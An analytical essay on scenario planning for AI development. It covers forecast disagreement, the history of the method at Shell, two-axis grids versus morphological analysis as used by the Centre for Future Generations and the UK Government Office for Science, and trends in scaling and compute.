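# Scenario planning for AI development when the speed of scaling and the control of AI are uncertain

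## Why planners use scenarios when forecasts of AI disagree

In scenario planning, planners write several coherent, contrasting accounts of how events could unfold, called scenarios, and test their plans against each one. The scenarios are not meant as predictions. American and French strategists devised the method in the decades after the Second World War, the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and governments and think tanks now use it to prepare for advances in artificial intelligence (AI). The two uncertainties that most distinguish AI scenarios are how fast AI systems become more capable and how many companies, states or people control the most advanced ones.

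The AI systems discussed here are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training takes an enormous amount of computing work, called compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The most capable systems at a given time and their developers are called the frontier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, estimate that training compute at the frontier has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Developers spend so heavily because of scaling, the improvement in models as compute, data and model size increase. A model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls roughly in proportion to C^(−b), where C is compute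 and b is a small positive number. Every doubling of compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−b), however large C already is. Much of the disagreement about AI's future arises because nobody has a comparable formula for how lower loss translates into abilities such as running a project or doing research.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and two kinds of answer

An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses cannot tell which will burn next year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases like this, where the odds can be calculated, and "uncertainty" for the rest. Deep uncertainty is an extreme form of Knight's uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects the main forces in a system,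 the probabilities of its key variables, or how to weigh one outcome against another. Disagreements about how to weigh outcomes are about values and would remain even if everyone knew what was coming. Arguments about the pace of AI are mostly about the model and the probabilities.

A forecast states what will probably happen, or how probable it is. In April and May 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50 percent probability of 2030 or earlier, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. (Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. According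 to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them finished a year of a contest run by a US intelligence research agency in the top 2 percent for accuracy.) Because these forecasts name a threshold and a date, planners can later check which was closest.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out three trajectories for AI progress to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues at its current rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and beats them in certain fields. If it takes off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office builds five scenarios on these trajectories and gives no likelihood for any of them. It expects the real future to mix elements of several. Percentages would make little sense, partly because the scenarios overlap and leave out other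 possibilities, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

Officials can use scenarios to see which developments might happen together. Two of the five scenarios share the middle trajectory. In one, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear; in the other, AI displaces workers widely and most of the profits go overseas. An official who knew exactly when AI could complete eight-hour software tasks would still not know from that date which of these outcomes to prepare for.

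Climate researchers have argued for years over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. Some hold that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future emissions. Others reply that readers who get no probabilities will supply their own, and worse ones. This concern applies to AI too, since a minister who reads five scenarios will still decide which one to worry about. Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to use both forecasts and scenarios. They point out that defence planners may disagree about how likely a given conflict is but plan for it anyway. Forecasts of AI can likewise help to pick out futures that are plausible and serious enough to need a plan. But knowing only that an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*,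 goes further and argues that under deep uncertainty, methods that rely on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Sarma and colleagues say that uncertainty of this kind may be resolved too late for the decisions that depend on it. The Government Office for Science also makes a stronger claim, that more data cannot resolve it. That is hard to accept, because every new model provides some data on how fast capabilities are growing.

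### How far the forecasts differ

The case for scenarios depends on why the forecasts disagree as well as on how much, because a wide margin of error does not by itself make the uncertainty deep. Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people can. The first four rows of the table come from Sarma and colleagues, and the last two come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

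| Method | Milestone | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | AGI by the platform's own criteria | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
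| Models based on compute | AGI | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (with newer trend data) |
| Expert panel | AGI by the panel's definition | none | 2050, if before 2100 (2026) |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | AGI by the panel's definition | none | 2047, if before 2100 (2026) |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Metaculus needs criteria that can be checked, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrower target makes its predicted dates earlier. The best-known compute model, built by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs and projects when AI developers will have that much available. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in one assumption can move the result by decades. Some leaders of frontier companies, who have a large financial stake in the answer, expect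 AGI within one to four years.

Definitions make a bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for machines that beat people at every task, even though such machines should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues give two explanations in their review. One is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, so the gap would reflect how slowly respondents expect employers and institutions to adapt. The other is framing, which would make the gap largely a result of how the survey asked the question. Readers cannot tell from the medians alone which explanation is right. The review also describes the earlier milestone inconsistently, once as machines that outperform people at every task and once as machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower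 standard. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) Even when the definition stays the same, the review reports, a change of framing can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

Forecasting Research Institute panelists estimated the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median is three years later than the median for "every task" in a survey done three years earlier, even though leaving out physical work seems to make the standard much easier to meet. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious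 than people who build AI.

The 2050 forecast assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 percent probability. The year with even odds overall is therefore the one where the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional forecast passes 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so the answer lies between those years, perhaps around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.

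Forecasts of AGI also change quickly. A thirteen-year shift between two surveys a year apart is a problem for anyone drawing up a twenty-year plan. Estimates from the other methods have moved in the same direction over the longer run, and Sarma and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that AGI is nearer than people used to think. Individual forecasters have been less consistent. Among those tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, also reports slightly shorter timelines, though for a different milestone, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

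Common definitions would remove some of this disagreement, but much would remain, according to Sarma and colleagues. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some expect further scaling, with modest improvements in method, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others believe that current models lack something essential, such as a working model of the physical world, and give dates from the 2030s to well past 2050. A third group thinks very capable systems could arrive soon but expects the economy to absorb them slowly. An average of these dates might be a year that hardly any of them believes in. It would also hide their disagreement about what drives progress. The uncertainty is deep because they disagree about this underlying model of progress.

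### From Kahn to Shell

The American strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote imagined futures for the US military at RAND in the 1950s, is usually credited with inventing scenario planning. Gaston Berger and others developed a similar method in France at about the same time. In *Living in the Futures*, a history of the method at Shell, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write that the American school came to assign probabilities to its scenarios, while the French school focused more on what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who shaped the practice at Shell, avoided both approaches and wanted scenarios above all to be plausible.

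Shell had reason to try something new because the computerised planning system it introduced in 1965, which looked six years ahead, got a lot wrong even within those six years. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, did not think better forecasters would solve the problem. He argued that forecasts are often right because the world often stays much the same, and that this makes them dangerous, since they fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most. In one of his examples, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

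Wack's first experiment with scenarios, at Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French state's regulation of the oil market. Managers learned little from the four resulting scenarios. The exercise became useful only when his team studied the uncertainties closely enough to see which outcomes past events had already determined. He compared these outcomes to a flood after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can tell roughly when the water will reach the cities downstream.

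By 1972 the team had examined the interests of each oil-producing country and concluded that supply would tighten and prices would rise. Shell's managers still expected steady expansion, so the planners also wrote a scenario in which it continued, and showed that this would require three miracles at once: vast discoveries in every oil province, producers willing to drain their reserves for other people's benefit, and no emergency that called for spare capacity. This got top management's attention, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack wrote that every manager decides using a mental model of the world, which he called a "microcosm", and that scenarios that leave it unchanged are "like water on a stone", however sound the analysis. So he now wanted scenarios to make managers doubt their model and build a new one for themselves.

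The oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in Shell's 1972 scenarios, and it established the reputation of scenario planning. Most of this history comes from people who worked at Shell, and one company's success is weak evidence that the method works. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, do report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the operation came close to shutting down at least three times.

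### Why speed and control

In AI policy, the assumption that most needs testing with scenarios is that there will be time to react and someone able to do so. The five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, differ along two axes that bear on this assumption, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its most advanced development.

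The speed of AI progress determines how much time institutions have to respond. An agency that reviews AI once a year can keep up with gradual improvement. But AI systems already help with AI research, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that if they take over more of it, years of advances could happen in months. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

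Who controls AI determines who can act. Explaining its choice of factors, the Centre for Future Generations reasons that a developer with a lead of a year or more would have more time to work on safety, and that governments would find it easier to intervene. Such a lead would also leave everyone else dependent on one company or state. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, work against this concentration of control, but nobody can recall them after release, and no single developer can then prevent their misuse.

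It is debatable whether these two uncertainties deserve priority over the others. The centre left job losses and the speed of adoption out of its core factors because it thinks both depend largely on other things, chiefly what AI systems can do and, for adoption, also who is competing to build them. The Government Office for Science treats both as separate uncertainties, and two of its scenarios show why, since they have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. Wack's French experiment is another reason for caution, because he also crossed two obvious uncertainties and learned little from the result. Özcan and colleagues built their scenarios from combinations of nine factors. They admit that their axes lack precise definitions and offer them only as a guide to where the scenarios stand relative to one another.

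## How a list of uncertainties becomes a few scenarios

A group of specialists asked what could change the course of AI will easily name twenty or thirty uncertainties. Even if each has only two possible outcomes, ten of them combine into 1,024 futures, far more than anyone can plan for. Scenario builders therefore have to discard almost all of these futures, and how they do it largely determines which ones a government prepares for.

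### The two-axis grid

In the most popular method, planners look for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly uncertain and very important to the outcome. They keep the top two and set the rest aside. They then choose two extreme outcomes for each factor and use the two factors as the axes of a grid. Each of the four quadrants becomes a scenario. A guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives the pace of AI adoption as an example of an axis, running from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption".

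A grid is quick to build and easy to explain. Planners often use it to test policies, according to Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, because a policy that holds up in all four quadrants can cope with a range of conditions. A grid also produces only four scenarios, which is the most that decision-makers can deal with systematically, according to the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden (cited in Johansen's 2018 *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*).

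UNDP's example also shows how easily a grid can leave out an important case. Adoption can be rapid and unequal at the same time, which is probably the combination a development agency should worry about most, but the axis has no place for it. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) argues that scenarios can safely be built on a distinction only if its two sides exclude each other and together cover every case. It critiques a published grid on digital transformation in which one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to active system-building by the state. A socialist command economy falls outside that axis. By the paper's count, the grid's two axes contain at least four separate yes-or-no distinctions, which would combine into sixteen scenarios instead of four.

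Planners who use a grid also treat its axes as independent, meaning that either outcome of one factor can occur with either outcome of the other. The textbook procedure by Wright and Cairns, which Roth and colleagues take as the standard, includes a test for this. If any quadrant looks implausible, planners should merge the two factors and use the next factor on their list as the second axis.

Checking for impossible combinations rules out only the worst pairs of uncertainties. In its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science expects highly capable AI to come from leading companies with vast amounts of data and compute, so fast progress would tend to go with concentrated control. Slow progress would give the makers of open-weight models time to catch up. All four combinations of speed and control are possible, so the pair passes the test, but these two combinations are more likely than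 the others, which a grid of four equal squares doesn't show.

The larger drawback of using two axes is that they leave out every other uncertainty. A grid of speed and control cannot show whether developers know how to make very capable AI safe, although rapid progress led by a single company would be very different with and without that knowledge. Roth and colleagues complain that a third factor can be included only by replacing one of the first two. The method is also less simple than it looks. Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, found that even planners from the same school interpret the grid in significantly different ways.

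### Checking combinations in pairs

Morphological analysis keeps more of the factors. Planners list a few possible states for each factor, form every combination of states, and then remove the combinations that they cannot or need not consider. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky proposed the general method and applied it to problems ranging from astronomy to politics. The method is difficult because it produces so many combinations. Their number is found by multiplying together the number of states for each factor. In an example from *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022), seven factors with six states each give 279,936 combinations.

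Seven factors with six states each produce 279,936 combinations, too many to review one by one, so analysts check pairs of states instead. If two states cannot exist together, every combination that contains both is ruled out. N factors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so seven factors form 21. Each pair of factors has 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of states, so analysts can screen all the combinations with 756 judgements.

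In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) uses examples from his own projects to show that the grounds for these judgements vary. Some states contradict each other by definition. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of equal shelter for everyone. Other pairs are logically possible but conflict with what people know about the world, such as a plan to reduce earthquake risk by preventing earthquakes. Some exclusions are value judgements. Swedish fire chiefs agreed that a rescue service could own specialised equipment without the training to use it, but they ruled the combination out as bad policy. Ritchey wants analysts to keep these grounds separate so that value judgements are not mistaken for evidence about what is possible. He also tells them to write down their reasons immediately,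 because they will soon forget them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose morphological analysis for its AI scenarios partly because of its use in Norwegian defence planning, which Johansen describes. The Norwegian group broke threats to the country into four factors (who acts, with what goal, by what method and with what means), which gave 768 combinations. The group made 176 pairwise judgements to reduce these to 12, then sorted the 12 into six classes, from strategic attack to crime.

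In one of those judgements, the group decided that no state could take military control of the whole of Norway, since Russia was the only candidate and did not have the forces to do it against NATO. Overthrowing the Norwegian government would require such control, so the judgement also eliminated every scenario with that goal. Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts reverse a contested judgement and see which scenarios return. An outsider who disagrees about Russia can at least find the exact cell in the table where the disagreement lies. It is hard to locate a disagreement that precisely in scenarios that a workshop simply thought up.

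### Nine yes-or-no questions

CFG began in August 2024 and drew up a list of 25 factors. Each had to be relevant to decisions, in the sense that a change in it might redirect billions in investment, say, or reshape an international agreement. CFG then cut the list to nine by looking for causal independence. It wanted factors from the middle of the causal chain, specific enough to act on but not mere consequences of something else on the list. It turned each one into a question with a yes or no answer. (Alignment, in the table, means making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend.)

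| Factor | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably plan and carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs, and perform at roughly human level on tests of agency |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
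| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent misuse that kills over a million people, does over 100 billion in economic damage or shifts election results by more than 3% |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that robustly gives AI systems their goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to judge their work |
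| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One company, government project or international consortium is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model whose training took more than 10^27 FLOP |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage, through investments of over $10 billion, nationalisation or far-reaching partnerships with companies |
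| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the development of AI above some threshold |

Exact thresholds make it possible to check most of the answers, but they produce some odd groupings. Leads of eleven and thirteen months fall on opposite sides of the threshold, while leads of thirteen months and five years are treated as the same.

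CFG set ten factors aside as "upstream" because it thinks they matter mainly through their effects on other factors. A public backlash, in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress, would make a treaty or an end to scaling more likely. Poor security at AI companies could let thieves leak a model's weights or help China catch up. A recession or a shortage of chips or training data would delay automated AI research. The list also included the US presidential election of November 2024, which was decided while the project was still running.

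Three more factors were "downstream", meaning that they follow largely from the rest. Besides mass adoption and job losses, CFG put a decisive strategic advantage here, which it defines as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence. It considers this a likely result of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. (Nine, ten and three make 22, although CFG describes its tables as the full list of 25.)

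Classifying a sudden take-off as an upstream factor is the most questionable of these decisions. CFG defines it as a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, and sets it aside because it would mostly increase the chance of misalignment. But the speed of the jump also determines whether a government has time to act. Without this factor, a jump within a month and a rise over several years both count as "yes" for automated AI research, and only the written narratives can show the difference.

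The nine remaining factors are less independent than CFG's criterion suggests. CFG itself says that powerful open-weight models limit how far any one developer can pull ahead. If the factors were completely independent, no combination could be excluded as inconsistent. Ritchey accepts such overlaps because he thinks they help to show where different ways of looking at a problem conflict.

### What the exclusions remove

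Nine questions with two answers each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG describes four exclusions, which it worked out by looking at pairs and triplets of factors. It says it removed combinations for being inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, often for more than one of these reasons. It does not say which reasons apply to each exclusion or how many combinations remain, but its definitions and explanations are clear enough for a reader to work out both.

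| Combination removed | Main ground | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 512 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement | Inconsistent | 448 |
| Escalating rivalry without automated AI research | Implausible | 336 |
| Neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment | Less relevant | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Less relevant | 210 |

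The total can be checked by counting the futures with and without automated AI research separately. If AI research becomes automated, the questions about agents, alignment and rivalry can each go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The exclusions allow three of the four combinations of answers on open-weight models and guardrails, and seven of the eight on the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, so there are 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 futures. If AI research does not become automated, the exclusions also fix the answers on alignment and rivalry. Only the question about agents can then go either way, which gives 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 futures. The two cases add up to 210, or 41% of the original 512.

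The exclusion of a front-runner alongside a narrow US lead follows almost entirely from the definitions, since an American developer cannot be at least a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. (A Chinese front-runner would strictly satisfy both definitions, because an American developer that trails is also "less than a year ahead".) An international consortium could be the front-runner while American and Chinese developers stay close together, which explains why the exclusion applies only where there is no multilateral agreement. CFG defines the narrow lead as less than a year in its list of factors, but as at least a year in its explanation of this exclusion. The list must have the intended definition, because under the other one an American front-runner would have a narrow lead and the exclusion would make no sense.

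Ruling out a scenario with an arms race but no automated AI research requires a judgement about how governments behave. CFG reasons that AI would probably not become a top national security priority without the exponential gains automated research could bring. That may be right, but two governments could each commit $10 billion because they fear the other is about to automate AI research, long before anyone has done it.

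CFG's remaining exclusions remove futures that could happen. CFG considers alignment less critical where AI research is not automated, because the systems would be less capable and less able to act on their own, so one of the two answers on alignment can stand for both. Oddly, the answer it keeps is "yes". Taken literally, this means that all 42 of the slower futures contain a solution to aligning AI that is too capable for people to judge.

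The treatment of open-weight models matters more. CFG says it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. (The printed notation instead excludes the opposite case, in which the guardrails fail, but the count is the same either way.) The choice is defensible for a project meant to prepare governments for trouble. But in the finished scenarios, powerful open-weight models always come with serious misuse, and a minister who reads only those scenarios could easily mistake an editorial decision for a finding.

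Of the 302 combinations excluded, 64 were ruled out as inconsistent, 112 as implausible and 126 as not relevant. Some combinations fail more than one of these tests, so applying the tests in a different order would shift the numbers somewhat. Still, only a small share was excluded for inconsistency. Ritchey reports that between 1 and 10% of combinations survive in most studies, far fewer than CFG's 41%, but he also says that models of the long-term future often keep a large share because distant developments are hard to rule out with confidence.

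### From 210 combinations to ten endings

There is no formula for reducing the 210 surviving combinations to a set that people can read. CFG grouped them into clusters representing distinct states of the world and discussed which were "must-have" scenarios. For a conflict between the US and China, for example, it started from automated AI research, a marginal American lead and no treaty. It then asked whether different answers on open-weight models or alignment would change the lesson for policymakers. If not, it worked those variations into other scenarios.

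This process produced ten narratives. CFG writes in one place that it had no fixed number in mind and in another that it aimed for ten at most, so the number probably depended as much on how many narratives people would read as on the analysis. Johansen shows which of the 12 Norwegian combinations went into which class. CFG publishes nothing similar for its 210 combinations, so an outsider can repeat its exclusions but not its grouping.

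Even a well-chosen combination describes only an end state. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that morphological analysis does not provide the sequence of events that leads there. CFG worked out that sequence by writing each scenario year by year. Several stories turned out to share their early years and split at a later event, and the published set has five scenarios with two endings each. Some of the discarded upstream factors, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, returned at this stage as events in the plot.

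Abdelwahed and colleagues use software to generate the scenarios. An analyst describes which events can happen, what each requires and what it changes, and the program searches for every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. They started it from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight narratives, and each of the three wars that broke out among those countries in the following five years appears at the end of one. The researchers did this work after the wars had happened, which makes the result less impressive. Nobody seems to have tried the approach on the future of AI.

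### The British version

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar method in 2023 for its first set of scenarios. It grouped factors together rather than discarding them as CFG did. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grouped 27 uncertainties into five critical ones: the capability of AI, ownership and access, safety, the extent of use, and geopolitics. Each became an axis with two extreme outcomes.

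Bundling uncertainties together discards less at the start but has the same problem as UNDP's axis. The "open access" end of GO-Science's ownership axis combines more start-ups, more open-source models, less investment per model, lower compute requirements and an unconstrained supply of chips. A future with excellent open-weight models and a severe chip shortage fits neither end. GO-Science concedes that its axes are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but says it needed them to reach a manageable number of scenarios and then added the complexity back.

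Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Checking in pairs saves no work here, because five axes have 40 pairs of outcomes, more than the number of whole combinations, but it does force people to think about each pair. In its account of the method, GO-Science does not identify the 19 combinations it dropped or explain what was wrong with each, so outsiders cannot follow Johansen's recommendation to test the contested judgements.

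Experts then voted on the 13, which helped to identify five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. Voting is an awkward way to choose a diverse set, because if most experts find the same kind of future interesting, a quite different kind can be left out. GO-Science also deliberately excluded largely benign futures, because it wanted scenarios that would test policy and assumed no new action by the British government. When it scored the final five from 1 to 5 on each axis, none scored above 3 for global cooperation.

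The 2026 edition has six axes, because the office separated the effect of AI on jobs from the extent of its use. It now scores outcomes on every axis from 1 to 5. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. Six axes with five values each allow 15,625 combinations, or 64 if only the extremes count. The office reworked its old scenarios rather than selecting afresh from these combinations, and it reports no new round of elimination or vote. An annex matches each new scenario with a predecessor and lists the changes, such as a cut in the take-off scenario's safety score from 4 to 1. The office added Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly complements workers, to balance risks with opportunities, and it is the only scenario with entirely new themes.

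Updating by hand is quick, which has some value in this field, but it leaves problems. The Slow Burn scenario scores 3 for access in its own description and 2 in the annex. The new axis also depends on the one it came from, since the office says that AI would have to be widely used before it could displace many workers. The 2026 edition does not consider whether some other combination of the six axes would have made a better scenario than the five inherited ones.

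### What the experts contributed

Much of this depends on the judgement of the experts involved. CFG says it consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, although its list has only 18 names, including three of its own senior fellows. It borrowed elements of the Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds. The experts received a first draft in September 2024, commented in writing, and joined structured discussions in November.

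CFG had assumed that an arms race between the US and China would lead to open conflict. Some of the experts' feedback suggested that the two sides might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the arms race scenario now has an ending for each outcome. Developments after the structured sessions got less scrutiny. One was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of strong models in January 2025, which contributed to a new ending for the take-off scenario, with AI development spread over more developers and countries. CFG also acknowledges that some of the experts it approached could not take part fully.

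CFG deliberately invited nobody directly affiliated with the AI industry. This protected it from commercial interests but excluded the people who see the newest models first. The experts were also not independent of CFG's sources. Two work at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* CFG used to set upper limits for its compute projections, and another works at Epoch AI, a research group whose data CFG used for the same purpose. If these experts found the scenarios plausible, that is partly because the scenarios drew on their own work.

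GO-Science consulted over 70 experts, including some from industry. It had to work quickly so that the scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and it warns that it may therefore have missed evidence or perspectives. It counted a scenario as plausible if the experts generally felt that it could happen, so a future that most of them had trouble imagining would not have qualified.

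Involving more experts does not necessarily produce bolder scenarios. Roth and colleagues quote a warning by Chermack and Coons that when everyone in a group has equal input, scenario planning can regress toward the mean and produce little that is new or provocative. Voting seems especially prone to this. Morphological analysis offers some protection because it lists strange combinations even if nobody would have thought of them, and someone then has to give a reason for excluding them. That protection depends on the quality of the written reasons, and CFG's are much easier to examine than GO-Science's.

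### Why neither project gives probabilities

CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to focus on each possible future and the decisions that could lead there rather than on which was most probable. The Government Office for Science says likelihoods are outside the scope of its work.

A scenario that combines many answers is improbable even when each answer is likely. If the nine factors were independent and a scenario had an 80% chance of being right about each, it would get all nine right only about 13% of the time. Each event the writers add to the story lowers the probability further, even though the details make the story more convincing. Because the factors do influence one another, a full account would need a probability for each of the 512 combinations rather than one for each factor, and nobody has the evidence for that.

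An earlier paper, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), applied morphological analysis to 14 factors with three or four states each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. In its surveys, 79 people rated how likely each state was, and 42 rated its impact. For the arrival of advanced AI, the average likelihood was 42% for under 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for over 40 years. These add up to 151%, although the periods don't overlap and the total should be no more than 100%.

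Kilian and colleagues then scored a pair of states by averaging their ratings. A fast take-off had a likelihood of 45% and centralised control of advanced AI had 38%, so the pair would get 41.5%. But a pair cannot be more likely than the less likely of its two states, which here is 38%. The scores would therefore mislead if read as probabilities, though they may still be useful for ranking concerns, and the researchers say that they did not set out to predict anything.

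Scenarios without numerical probabilities still depend on judgements of likelihood. CFG removed arms races without automated AI research, in effect treating them as too unlikely to include, and GO-Science removed whatever it found implausible. Both projects drop futures below a cut-off and give all the others the same standing. Johansen defends this practice on the grounds that a scenario belongs in the set because it might happen, however improbable it is, and Abdelwahed and colleagues likewise treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. That is reasonable for testing plans, but readers can easily mistake equal standing for equal probability. For example, one of CFG's five scenarios is a plateau, in which AI capabilities improve only slowly from some point on, but that is no reason to give a plateau a one-in-five chance.

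## How scenarios represent the speed of capability growth

The speed of AI progress depends on how quickly developers can add compute, data and better algorithms, and on how much these additions improve AI's useful abilities. Researchers can measure the inputs fairly well. They disagree much more about how much improvement the inputs produce, so two scenarios with similar amounts of compute can have very different outcomes.

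### What scaling laws leave open

Scaling laws describe diminishing returns. If b, the exponent in the formula for loss, is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by 11% again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. A developer who relied on compute alone would have to spend billions of dollars to lower the loss by another 11%.

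Scaling laws have held while models grew a millionfold, and investors rely on them when they pay for larger data centres. Bengio and colleagues point out that the laws are only an observed regularity, which could break down at scales nobody has tried. They also predict a technical measure of error, which isn't what customers pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

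A steady fall in an AI system's error rate can look like a sudden jump in ability followed by a plateau to someone who counts only finished jobs. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a system with a 5% chance of error at each step will finish it 0.6% of the time. Cutting the error rate fivefold, to 1%, raises this to 37%. A second fivefold cut, to 0.2%, raises it to 82%, and a third raises it to 96%. Real systems can catch some of their own mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

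AI capabilities sometimes jump suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, which complicates writing scenarios that specify what AI will be able to do in 2029.

### The inputs and their limits

The growth rates below come from Bengio and colleagues and from the 2026 scenarios of the Government Office for Science.

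| Input | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest models | About fivefold a year |
| Performance of the leading chip clusters | Doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Two- to sixfold a year |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5- to 2.7-fold a year |
| Capital spending of the big technology companies | More than 70% in the past year |

Chip clusters have improved much more slowly than training compute has grown. Developers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as by running their clusters for longer. They can't keep lengthening training runs forever, because a model that takes years to train will be out of date when it is finished. The office cites an estimate that progress could slow because longer development delays investors' returns, which may discourage them from investing.

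Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less compute to reach the same performance. Effective compute grows by the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. In 2025, CFG multiplied four- to fivefold yearly growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency and got 12- to 15-fold a year. It called this an "effective capability gain", although the figure measures inputs to models rather than what they can do. The uncertainty about efficiency also compounds quickly. Over four years, a twofold yearly gain becomes 16-fold and a sixfold gain becomes almost 1,300-fold.

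Developers can also use compute at run time by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. This has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. It also makes the size of a training run a poorer guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks.

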